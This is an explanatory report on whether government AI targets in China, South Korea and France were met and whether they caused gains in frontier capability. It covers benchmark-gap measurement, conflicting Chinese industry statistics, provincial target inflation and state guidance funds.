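# Government AI industry targets and frontier AI capability in China, South Korea and France

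## What did the governments promise, and what would count as success?

Since 2016 the governments of China, South Korea and France have all published plans to build up their artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Such plans are a form of industrial policy, which is government action that aims to change which industries a country has, through money, purchases, rules or targets. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set an output target, meaning a money value for the industry to reach by a given year. South Korean governments aimed for a place in world rankings and, later, a level of performance for Korean AI models. French governments mostly promised money for research, training and computing.

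Much of the dispute over whether such targets work concerns China. In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). One goal was a core AI industry, meaning firms whose main business is AI, worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. By that figure, China met the target five years early. Chinese laboratories also came close to the best in the world. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, said China had gone from as much as five years behind the United States to a few months behind.

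Those two facts may be cause and effect, but a worldwide boom could have expanded the industry whatever the State Council wrote in 2017, and private investors could have paid for the laboratories. So there are three separate questions, which people often treat as one: did the country hit its target, did its capability rise, and did the target cause the rise?

### The promises

| Government and year | Promise | Kind of goal |
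|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030; world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | Output; ranking |
| South Korea, 2016 | 1 trillion won of AI investment by 2020, including a public-private research centre | Research capacity |
| South Korea, 2019 | By 2030, up to 455 trillion won in economic effect, third place in digital competitiveness, and 95% of the US level in AI technology | Output; ranking; research capacity |
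| South Korea, 2025 | Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of global models from the previous six months; a place among the top three AI powers | Model performance; ranking |
| France, 2018 | €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, with research institutes and talent at the centre | Research capacity |
| France, 2021 | More AI specialists in training, and more AI in firms | Research capacity; adoption |
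| France, 2025 | More computing capacity and wider use of AI, with about €109 billion of announced investment, most of it private | Research capacity; adoption |

China's numerical targets are the most precise, and they cover more than the core industry. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council also wanted "related industries", the larger group of businesses that AI drives, to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2020, 5 trillion by 2025 and 10 trillion by 2030. Other goals had no figures, such as technology "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, so nobody can judge whether they were met without first choosing a measure. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese policy, complained that the plan was no moonshot. In his part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, he compared it to a Santa's list, with little on method beyond spending.

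South Korea made its first promise in reaction to a Go match in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. The government announced the 1 trillion won (about $863 million) two days after the match, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023). The 2019 figures come from the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The 455 trillion won was an upper estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy, so it can't be compared directly with the Chinese count of AI firms. The ranking goal started from tenth place, and the technology goal from an official estimate that Korea was at 82% of the American level.

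According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, the 95% in the 2025 goal instead applies to foundation models (large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) and is measured against models released worldwide in the past six months. The ranking goal in the same row was a campaign pledge. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) put its cost at 100 trillion won over five years.

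Unlike China and South Korea, France did not include an output total or a model score among its main promises. Korean officials who surveyed their rivals in 2019 summarised the French strategy of March 2018 as an attempt to compete with the AI powers, build data and AI ecosystems, and deal with jobs and ethics. Success therefore has to be judged by spending and research institutions, which France's national audit office has since examined.

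These kinds of goal also differ in how much the result depends on other countries. A country can meet an output target whatever its rivals do, but it can only take third place in a ranking if another country drops. Korea's 2025 goal is harder still, because the performance it requires rises with every strong release abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" to Announce First Achievements at COEX on the 30th* (2025) calls it a "moving target" for this reason.

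### How far behind is a model?

Frontier capability means performing at or near the level of the world's best general-purpose AI models at a given date. Analysts usually express a country's gap to the frontier in months or as a share of the leader's benchmark score.

Analysts measure lag in months by finding when the leader released a model as good as the follower's best one. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag is about six months.

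That is a backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If both sides improve along straight lines, the backward gap is the difference in score divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the forward gap is the same difference divided by the follower's rate. A slower follower therefore needs more time to catch up than the backward gap suggests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model of July 2026. The backward gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward gap was eleven months, counted from the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the date when Chinese models should match it if trends continue.

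For the share measure, a Korean example will do. In August 2026 the best entry in South Korea's state-run model contest scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus led with 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Dividing 47 by 63 gives 75%, and 95% of 63 would have been about 60. (Money Today put the required score at just over 57, which implies a slightly lower reference model. The Korean entry misses on either reading.)

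A model's score as a share of the best model's score depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% against 95.5% for the best model, a share of 96%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%, a share of 52%. GLM-5.2 would therefore meet a government's 95% target on the first test and fall far short of it on the second.

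The same capability gap can produce very different shares, depending on how hard the test is. On CAISI's capability scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the follower solves 10 of 11 tasks on an easy test, its odds are 10 to 1 and the odds for a leader 400 points ahead are 100 to 1. The leader therefore solves 99% of the tasks, and the follower's share of the leader's score is 92%. If the follower solves only 1 of 11 tasks on a hard test, the same leader solves half, and the follower's share is 18%.

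Chinese models can be close to American ones in test scores and still lag by many months. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the scores of the top American and Chinese models differed by 2.7%. The same month, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a different Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

Months are probably the better unit for judging policy, since an easy test cannot shrink a gap in months in the same way. The gap still depends on the choice of index. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while the 4.4 to 5.3 months above came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for how hard each benchmark is. The gap also depends on which models laboratories choose to release, and scaling01 suspects that American firms were holding back their strongest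 ones.

### Capability and use

Applied deployment is the use of AI in products, factories, public services or policing, whoever built the underlying model. A Korean factory that inspects welds with an American model adds to Korean deployment but not to Korean frontier capability. Officials in Seoul assessed the two separately when they judged their model contest. Digital Today describes an "AI Frontier Index" for model performance and an "AI Diffusion Index" for usability, running costs and effects on the wider economy.

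A state that pays for cameras and factory software can easily have frontier laboratories too, though commentary on China sometimes presents the two as alternatives. Once a laboratory has trained a model, thousands of firms can build on it, more cheaply if it is open-weight, and sales to those firms can pay for the next model. But wider use of AI can also compete with frontier development for scarce engineers and advanced chips, since a chip serving customers is not available for training.

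An output total does not show how much of an AI industry consists of building models. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported a breakdown of the 2025 total by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Applications made up 55%, foundations such as infrastructure 38%, and models and frameworks 7%. Without models and frameworks, the total would still be more than 1.1 trillion yuan, which exceeds the 2030 goal. This calculation slightly overstates what would remain, because some applications run on Chinese models and would have shrunk without them, but China could still have met its headline target with hardly any model industry. The total also does not show that the model layer grew fastest, by 189% in a year.

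### Three tests of credit

Crediting a government with a result requires some idea of what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe that, but we can check the timing and the money, and compare the country with places that had no target.

State support can have produced a capability only if the support came first. China's State Council said in its July 2017 AI plan that the country already led the world in voice and visual recognition, so the plan cannot have created that lead, though earlier state programmes may have contributed to it. Z.ai was founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, after the plan, but that alone does not show that the plan led to it. Timing can rule out a claim but is weak evidence for one, particularly when a single event prompts both the policy and the industry's work. In South Korea, for example, companies as well as the government watched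 the AlphaGo match, so it could have influenced both.

The public share of funding should include grants, equity, state purchases and cheap computing. It is hard to estimate for China's 2017 plan as a whole, because the OECD's catalogue entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, lists no budget information and notes an evaluation whose results are not public. South Korea's 2025 contest is far easier to follow. It offers 500 graphics processors per team at the start and more than 1,000 for teams that advance, with 157.6 billion won to lease them. Even when the share is well documented, it doesn't show how much the public money mattered, because that money may replace private money that would have come anyway, or a small grant may keep a firm alive until investors notice it.

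The US government had no output target for AI, yet Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that American developers built every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025. A country can therefore lead without a target. A target may still help a country that starts from behind, without American capital or American access to chips, so it is more useful to compare Chinese firms with and without state backing, or to compare China with South Korea and France, which had their own plans. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers in 2017, expected the private sector's momentum to put China among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, and added that "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". Their forecast was about applications, and frontier language models did not yet exist in anything like their present form.

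Meeting a target does not by itself pass any of these tests, because the target may have been low. The Chinese goals for 2020 and 2025 imply growth of about 22% a year, which a young industry in a boom could manage without government help. The actual figure for 2025 was three times that year's goal, and such a large overshoot makes it harder to credit the plan. Its measures may have worked far better than the drafters expected, but a global boom or a broader definition of the industry would produce the same number. CAICT, which estimates the total, also led the drafting of the standards that define an AI company. Governments also tend to set targets for industries that already look promising, in which case the capability is partly a cause of the target.

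Missing a target proves just as little. Korean models can improve a great deal on state-supplied chips and still fall short of the 95% target, because the best foreign models are improving too.

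## Did China hit its 2017 output targets, and what do the totals measure?

By the government's own count, China passed the plan's 2030 output target of 1 trillion yuan in 2025. Officials put the core AI industry above that level at a conference on December 26, 2025, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). Less than four weeks later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put it above 1.2 trillion yuan, or $172 billion, according to Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026). Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how rough the estimates are. The ministry's figure also exceeds the target in dollars, which The Diplomat put at $147.7 billion when the plan came out.

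Other bodies have counted the same industry and reached very different totals.

### What the State Council asked for

Each of the plan's three stages paired a monetary output target with goals that had no figure attached. According to DigiChina's translation, China was to match the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary innovation centre by 2030. The State Council also wanted the first ethical norms by 2020 and the beginnings of a body of AI law by 2025.

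The targets for related industries are about seven times the core target for 2020, 12.5 times for 2025 and ten times for 2030. The drafters evidently expected each yuan of AI sales to bring several more in the businesses that use AI. But the counting rule determines whether the total includes, for example, a car maker whose vehicles have a voice assistant, and the ministry announced only the core figure for 2025.

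In 2017 the State Council listed basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips among China's weaknesses. The output targets don't measure progress on any of these. A firm that sells translation gadgets built on foreign chips can add as much to the total as a firm that designs chips. The drafters may have reasoned that a bigger industry would eventually pay for the research, and the plan does tell officials to follow the market and let companies take the lead.

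### The ministry's product list

In December 2017 the industry ministry turned the first stage into an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in full. The plan named eight kinds of product to develop first: connected vehicles with automated driving, service robots, drones, systems that read medical images, video image recognition, voice interaction, machine translation and smart-home devices. It also covered sensors, chips and factory equipment, and many of its goals were numerical.

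| Product | Goal for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Over 97% detection; over 90% correct recognition |
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy across settings; over 92% from five metres away |
| Voice assistants | Over 90% accuracy in recognising what the user wants |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85% accuracy |
| Medical imaging | Over 95% detection of common diseases; under 1% false negatives and 5% false positives |
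| Chips for data centres | 128 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and over 1 trillion per watt |
| Smart televisions | Over 90% of the market |
| Digital workshops | Operating costs and product development time both down 20% |

Engineers can check most of these goals, and companies seem to have met at least one of them early. *人工智能：部分技术开始引领* (2019), an article in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报), put speech recognition accuracy on the main platforms, including Baidu and iFlytek, above 97%. The ministry's 96% target was an average across settings, though, and the newspaper's figure may come from easier conditions. The State Council had claimed a world lead in speech recognition before the ministry wrote its list, so meeting this goal required little more than continued progress in a strong field.

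Neither the products nor the numerical goals include a general-purpose language model. The closest items are translation and voice assistants, both narrow tasks. The State Council came closer in July 2017, with a passage on machines that understand and generate text across languages, styles and subjects. This was the last of eight key technologies on its list, though the order may not matter. By December the ministry had reduced it to translation and voice commands.

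The ministry can hardly be blamed for this omission. Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, only six months before the action plan, and OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until June 2018. The ministry's chip goals name the designs that were standard at the time, such as convolutional and recurrent networks. But the omission limits the credit the state can take for the language models that Chinese laboratories built later. The laboratories were not working from this list, though the government may have helped them in other ways.

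The ministry expected to pay for the work from existing state funds and encouraged local governments to add their own money. It also promised to "establish an AI industry statistics system", but more than eight years later statisticians were still testing one.

### Who counts the industry

Estimates disagree on whether China hit its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry. The Shenzhen AI Industry Association put that year's core industry at 325.1 billion yuan, up 16.7%, according to Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021). This is more than twice the target, and the growth rate implies about 279 billion yuan in 2019, so China would have passed the target before the deadline. But 艾媒咨询's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020), a report by the market-research firm iiMedia, put the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019. By that estimate, the industry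 would have had to roughly triple in a year to reach the target.

Counts of AI companies are also inconsistent. The Shenzhen association counted 6,425 AI-related companies at the end of 2020. CAICT, the ministry's research institute, counted just over 5,300 in September 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025). China is unlikely to have lost a thousand AI companies during a boom, so the two bodies were almost certainly counting different things.

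The totals for 2024 have the same problem. In the middle of that year, Global Times, a state newspaper, put the core industry at more than 500 billion yuan. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's main internet statistics, later reported more than 700 billion for 2024, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). CAICT reported more than 900 billion for 2024, with growth of 24%. That implies about 730 billion for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with "more than 500 billion" in mid-2024. Either the official definition widened after mid-2024 or CAICT's method was broader from the start. Comparing the mid-2024 figure with the 1.2 trillion for 2025 gives growth of 140% in about a year and a half, while CAICT's own series gives roughly 70% over two years.

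City governments also publish counts, and these don't add up to the national ones. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) put the capital's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, or half the national total, which fits the 700 billion count. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) put Shanghai above 550 billion yuan in 2025, after growth of more than 30%, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. Together the two cities would have had about 770 billion yuan that year, more than the national total Beijing was using, even before counting Guangdong, where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters, or Zhejiang, where Alibaba is based.

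The largest disagreement is between two institutes of the same ministry. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that the China Center for Information Industry Development put 2025 revenue in the core AI sector at 4.77 trillion yuan, about four times CAICT's figure for the same year. The center's category, "core industries for smart economy", must be much broader than CAICT's, and its total is close to the 5 trillion yuan that the State Council wanted from related industries by 2025.

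Even by the lower of the recent counts, China would still meet the target early. If the industry grew from 700 billion yuan in 2024 at 20% a year, the rate that the internet centre reported, it would reach 1 trillion in 2026, four years ahead of the plan. The choice of definition changes the date by about a year, but it has a much larger effect on how much of the total can reasonably be called AI.

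### What "core" has included

The ministry calls its 1.2 trillion yuan total the "core AI industry". CAICT reports the same total but calls it the "AI industry", and more than half of it is applications. So even within one ministry, the line between the core and related industries is unclear, and the 2017 targets depend on that line.

Statisticians have to define the AI industry using categories from a national classification that dates from 2017. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) describe a trial in which they counted every firm in the categories they judged to belong wholly to the core industry. (Geng works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics.) Their catalogue for Zhejiang province includes chip making, computer manufacture, internet access, search engines, content for animation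 and games, and online platforms for everyday services. A game studio therefore counts as core AI even if it has never trained a neural network.

For firms outside the catalogue, the researchers searched descriptions of each firm's main business for 110 keywords, and government departments then confirmed the matches. The keywords include obvious terms such as "deep learning" and "facial recognition", but also "blockchain", "database" and "integrated circuits". The researchers left out the wider use of AI in other industries until they can measure it. In their trial results for an unnamed region, core revenue rose 11.6% in 2024 while profits fell 2.1%, a decline that an output target does not measure.

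A definition written at the time of the plan would also have gone out of date. Zhu and colleagues trace how official descriptions of the industry changed. A standards institute's 2018 white paper divided it into core, associated and derivative businesses, and the 2021 edition used foundation, technology and application layers. The ministry's 2024 guide has separate layers for frameworks and for models, mainly large models, which had almost no sales in 2018.

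This probably explains much of the delay in setting a standard. In June 2026 the conference abstract *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* still described only pilot calculations for provinces. Two months later Xinhua reported on CAICT's two draft standards, which are meant to give statisticians, officials and businesses the same rules and should make future totals easier to compare. The State Council set its targets nine years before the drafts, and nobody can now say exactly which businesses it meant to include.

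### What the 1.2 trillion yuan consists of

The segment growth rates CAICT published for 2025 are consistent with the segments' shares of the industry and with its overall growth. If the 2025 total was 1,200 billion yuan, applications (55%) came to 660 billion, foundations (38%) to 456 billion, and models and frameworks (7%) to 84 billion. Applications grew by 22%, foundations by 59%, and models and frameworks by 189%, which puts their 2024 totals at 541 billion, 287 billion and 29 billion. These add up to 857 billion, the same 2024 total implied by the whole industry's growth of 40%.

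CAICT's published figures for 2024, in TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025), are slightly higher because the 2025 figure of "more than 1.2 trillion" is a minimum. Applying the 2025 growth rates to the 2024 figures suggests that the true estimate for 2025 was about 1.275 trillion. The 2023 figures can be calculated from the 2024 growth rates.

| Segment (billion yuan) | 2023, implied | 2024, published | 2025, implied | Share of the growth in 2025 |
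|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 501 | 566.5 | 691 | 34% |
| Foundations | 201 | 309.9 | 493 | 50% |
| Models and frameworks | 27 | 31.5 | 91 | 16% |
| Total | 729 | 907.9 | 1,275 | 100% |

Models and frameworks rose from about 3% of the industry to 7% in one year, after growing more slowly than the rest of the industry in 2024. Half of the new money in 2025 went to foundations, as expected during a worldwide rush to build data centres.

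Applications are still the largest part, and much of their growth in 2024 came from AI-powered phones, computers and connected vehicles. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of a device's price counts as AI. A ministry official quoted by 王, 孙 and 杜 (2026) in *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, said that companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026. If the average device cost 3,000 yuan, 100 million of them would come to 300 billion yuan at full price, but 15 billion if only a twentieth of the price counted as AI. The ministry estimated the entire core industry at more than 750 billion yuan for the same six months, according to 央视新闻's *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026).

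That half-year figure also suggests slower growth. Doubling it gives 1.5 trillion yuan for 2026, about a fifth more than the 2025 estimate, compared with growth of 40% the year before. Growth could still be higher if the second half is strong.

Such a total also differs from a contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts only the value each firm adds. TechNode describes CAICT's segment figures as revenue, which can count the same yuan several times. If a chip maker sells a chip for 100 yuan, a server maker sells the server containing it for 150, and a cloud company charges customers 250 to use that server, the three firms' revenue totals 500 yuan, but they have added at most 250 yuan of value. Unless statisticians correct for this double counting, it grows with the number of layers in the industry.

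Sales don't measure capability either. Model revenue can triple because the models got better, because more customers bought them, or because developers began charging for what they had given away. An excellent open-weight model may earn its developer very little, since anyone can run it without paying. According to Xinhua, the industry minister said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world in downloads of open-source models over the previous year. Yet models and frameworks made up only 7% of the industry's revenue. A company that trains a model for its own search engine may also record the income as application revenue.

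Sales growth can be a misleading measure of AI capability. In 2024, Chinese revenue from models and frameworks grew by 18%, while the industry as a whole grew by 24%. Yet in January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones.

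## Why did Chinese provinces promise more than the national plan, and what did their money buy?

The State Council asked for a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, and the provinces promised a total of 429 billion. The provincial total comes from a 2020 essay by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, for the British innovation foundation Nesta. Xinhua reported figures that put the core industry at 68.6 billion yuan in 2018, so meeting the provinces' targets would have required a sixfold increase in two years. Even by the Shenzhen association's high count for 2020, the industry fell about a quarter short of the provincial total.

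These promises mattered because local governments do much of China's public spending on science and technology. According to Ding, their share rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016.

### What the provincial sum contains

A second count gives almost the same total. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh collected the provincial plans that cite the national one and found core goals totaling 432 billion yuan for 2020. Some of their figures, in billions of yuan, are below.

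| Government | Core AI, 2020 | Core AI, 2025 | Related industries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | 150 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Beijing (estimated) | 112 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Shanghai ("important AI industry") | 100 | none | none |
| Guangdong | 50 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Sichuan | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Anhui | 15 | 50 | 450 |
| All provinces with a goal | 432 | 704 | 4,670 |

The total is less reliable than it looks. Beijing cannot have promised 112 billion yuan for 2020, because it issued the plan used for that figure in May 2023. Khanal and colleagues calculated the figure backwards from a later goal, using a growth rate, and did the same for Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei. Shanghai never used the word "core". Excluding these five leaves eight provinces, whose goals add up to 142 billion yuan.

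The eight provinces exclude Beijing and Shanghai, which had 43% and 15% of China's AI firms, according to an estimate Ding cites. The eight were therefore promising 95% of the national target with at most 42% of the firms.

Sichuan is the standard example of an infeasible goal. In his essay for Nesta, Ding gives its target as "1000", with no unit, and says this was double Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Chinese plans usually count in units of 100 million yuan, so the target would be 100 billion yuan, the figure Khanal and colleagues list for 2025. But in their table, Sichuan's goals are well below Beijing's in both years, probably because the two accounts draw on different Beijing documents. Even by the table's figures, Sichuan promised about nine times as much output per existing AI firm as Beijing.

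Other goals were less extreme. Guangdong's core AI industry was worth about 26 billion yuan when the province announced its plan, according to Asia Times, so its 2020 goal meant roughly doubling a young industry during a boom.

Anhui also had an existing base for its goal of 15 billion yuan. The province planned to build on China Speech Valley, a speech-recognition park in its capital, Hefei, according to Yicai Global's *Anhui to push for USD2.3 billion AI industry by 2020*. Anhui's officials have since widened what they count as AI. China Daily's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* quotes a provincial official who said that 818 projects "related to the AI industry" had started in 2022, with investment of around 600 billion yuan, twelve times the core output the province wanted for 2025. Henan's goal of 70 billion yuan by 2022 covered core and related industries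 together, as China Daily's *AI industry booming in central China's Henan* reports.

### Who followed whom

Some cities, including Hangzhou and Hefei, had AI policies before the State Council issued its national plan in July 2017. Ding treats these two as the most promising local efforts outside the biggest cities. Most of the country acted after the plan, and by the end of 2018 more than 20 provinces had issued a total of at least 30 AI policies.

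Provinces with stronger companies and universities tended to take longer over their plans. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the faster provinces copied the national text to show loyalty, with little thought about how to carry it out.

The provinces also had different priorities from the State Council. The national plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times, while all the provincial plans together mention it 11 times. Anhui's plan gives competition with other provinces as a main reason for having one. Provincial officials wrote far more about applications, services and enterprises than about basic theory or core algorithms, which the State Council had listed among the country's weaknesses. A province that cares about local output has good reason to prefer a factory that puts speech chips in toys to a laboratory, because anyone can use the laboratory's results.

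### Why targets grow on the way down

Economists have studied the same inflation in targets for gross domestic product (GDP) and call it "top-down amplification". The central government announces a growth target, provinces set higher ones, and cities set higher ones still. According to *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), provincial five-year targets were typically 10–30% above the national one, and annual city targets were two to three percentage points above those of their provinces.

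Provinces set targets above the national one partly to protect their leaders. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) point out in *Taming Cycles* that a province with a higher target can miss it and still satisfy Beijing. The higher target also puts pressure on the cities below, whose leaders then set their own targets higher still.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition for promotion. Officials at each level compete for a few posts above them, and their superiors use the target to signal how much growth will count toward promotion. A higher target makes promotion depend more on growth, so subordinates work harder. But if the competition becomes too intense, some decide the chance of promotion isn't worth the effort and give up.

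A simple model of the contest shows why this leads to higher targets at lower levels. Suppose that n identical officials compete for a promotion worth V. Each one's chance of winning is his effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all the officials' efforts, each raised to the power r. The exponent r measures how sharply the superior rewards performance. Each official's expected gain is his chance of winning times V, minus his effort. Each will then choose an effort of rV(n − 1)/n² and win with probability 1/n, so his expected gain is V/n − rV(n − 1)/n², which is positive only if r is below n/(n − 1).

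A superior with fewer subordinates can push each of them harder before any of them quits. The number of competitors falls at each step down the Chinese hierarchy, so the limit on r rises, from 1.03 with 31 provincial leaders to 1.11 with ten city leaders and 1.14 with eight county leaders. The full model has three layers of government whose efforts jointly produce growth, but the reasoning is the same. Li and colleagues tested its prediction and found that provinces with more cities under them set lower targets.

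This research is about GDP and applies only partly to AI. Statisticians publish GDP every year, and it has long counted in officials' promotions. The core AI industry had no agreed definition, so officials risked little by announcing extravagant goals. That may be why the AI goals exceeded the national figure by so much more than GDP targets do. A rival explanation is that officials set high targets to signal loyalty. Li and colleagues found that this did not fit some of their GDP data, but it seems to fit AI better, where a province could copy the national plan and add its own number.

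A province can meet its AI goal by attracting firms from another province, so each plan may have been feasible alone even though the plans were not all feasible together.

Chang and colleagues found that when a province fell one percentage point short of its growth target, infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4% of GDP. After 2010, a city shortfall of the same size was associated with extra local government debt of 0.76% of GDP. They estimate that such shortfalls added 14% of GDP to local debt between 2011 and 2019. Over the same years, a province's GDP growth stopped predicting its listed companies' revenue growth or how much its households bought. Kefan Chen found that firms' output also rises systematically around the point where the local government meets its target.

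### How a guidance fund works

Local governments once supported favoured industries mainly with subsidies. An amendment to the national Budget Law, passed in August 2014, made that harder by restricting local borrowing, and a State Council notice that December stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed growth, and local governments could buy shares in companies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that cities that had relied more on subsidies then increased their equity investment more than other cities did.

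Local governments usually invest through government guidance funds. A city might put in 1 billion yuan and announce a "target capital size" of 4 billion, with the rest to come from private investors, state-owned companies and state banks. A management firm then invests the money in start-ups in sectors the government has chosen, often through smaller funds run by venture capitalists. If a start-up lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer, the fund sells its shares and the investors split any profit. Many local governments require their funds to invest locally.

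A guidance fund's target capital size is a fundraising goal, so it can be many times what the government has paid in. Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* cites a private equity executive who said that governments in rich coastal provinces could raise up to 70% of the target, while some northern provinces might contribute only up to 10% and leave the rest to the fund managers.

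Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 guidance funds by 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion). Only 26% had reached their target capital, although another 61% were still raising money. Only 34% had made any investment. An earlier industry report found that funds had raised only about 4 trillion yuan in 2019, against targets of around 10 trillion.

The best venture capitalists had little reason to take part. They could raise money elsewhere without conditions, and local governments often wanted private investors to put in two or three times as much as the state. Private money made up only 15% of the capital in a sample of 235 funds that national auditors examined in 2016. Many provinces also had few start-ups worth buying.

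Career incentives made matters worse. Local leaders usually move on after a few years, and their successors would rather launch their own funds than answer for inherited ones. The executive whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the result to abandoned construction projects. Announcing a fund or making another pledge brings political benefit at once, and any losses come later. Tianjin's $15 billion AI fund attracted attention abroad, but according to an analysis that Ding cites, the figure was neither annual nor limited to research, and the city had not spent it.

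Fundraising may have improved since. Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts commitments, which are promises to pay, at 6.44 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, against targets of 10.39 trillion. These figures exclude infrastructure partnerships.

### What the venture money bought

The most detailed evidence on state investment in Chinese AI comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), in which Beraja, Peng and colleagues collected data on 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. State funds put 73% of their money into other funds, which makes it hard to see where it ends up. The researchers used company registration records to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership, until they had linked more than 90% of it to firms that produce something. They found investments in 45,419 firms, which suggests that Wei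 and colleagues, who relied on a commercial database, undercounted the active funds.

State investors put about 23% of their money into AI firms, or $184 billion into 9,623 companies. That is 20% of $912 billion, so the 23% is probably a share of the money the researchers could trace. They identified AI firms by searching business descriptions for keywords that included "big data" and "automation" as well as "machine learning". Private funds put 21% of their money into the same group, so state investors favoured AI only slightly more than private ones did, despite the national plans.

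Private venture capital clusters on the rich coast, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread roughly in line with where AI firms are, with somewhat more than a proportional share in poorer provinces. Beraja and colleagues see the government money as filling a gap, because restrictions on moving within China keep some founders away from the cities where private investors work.

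They also found that, before investment, the firms chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. After investment, the state-backed firms increased their software production by around 500% by the end of 2023. They grew faster than the privately backed firms, which still produced more in total.

"Growth" here means growth in the number of software products, so a firm that starts with few products can more easily reach a high percentage. If a state-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12, it has grown by 500%. A privately backed firm that goes from 6 to 24 has grown by only 300% but added almost twice as many products. The count also treats a staff attendance app and a language model as one product each. A firm could therefore multiply its output without approaching frontier capability, which the study does not measure.

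Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% got the government's first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors read the state's choice as a signal. The order alone doesn't show this, because government funds may simply invest earlier in a firm's life. But two other findings fit the signalling account. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm directly than when the money had arrived through another fund, and the difference was greatest for firms with little software to show. Investors may still have valued a firm's political connections more than the state's judgement of its technology, and the researchers accept that this could play a role.

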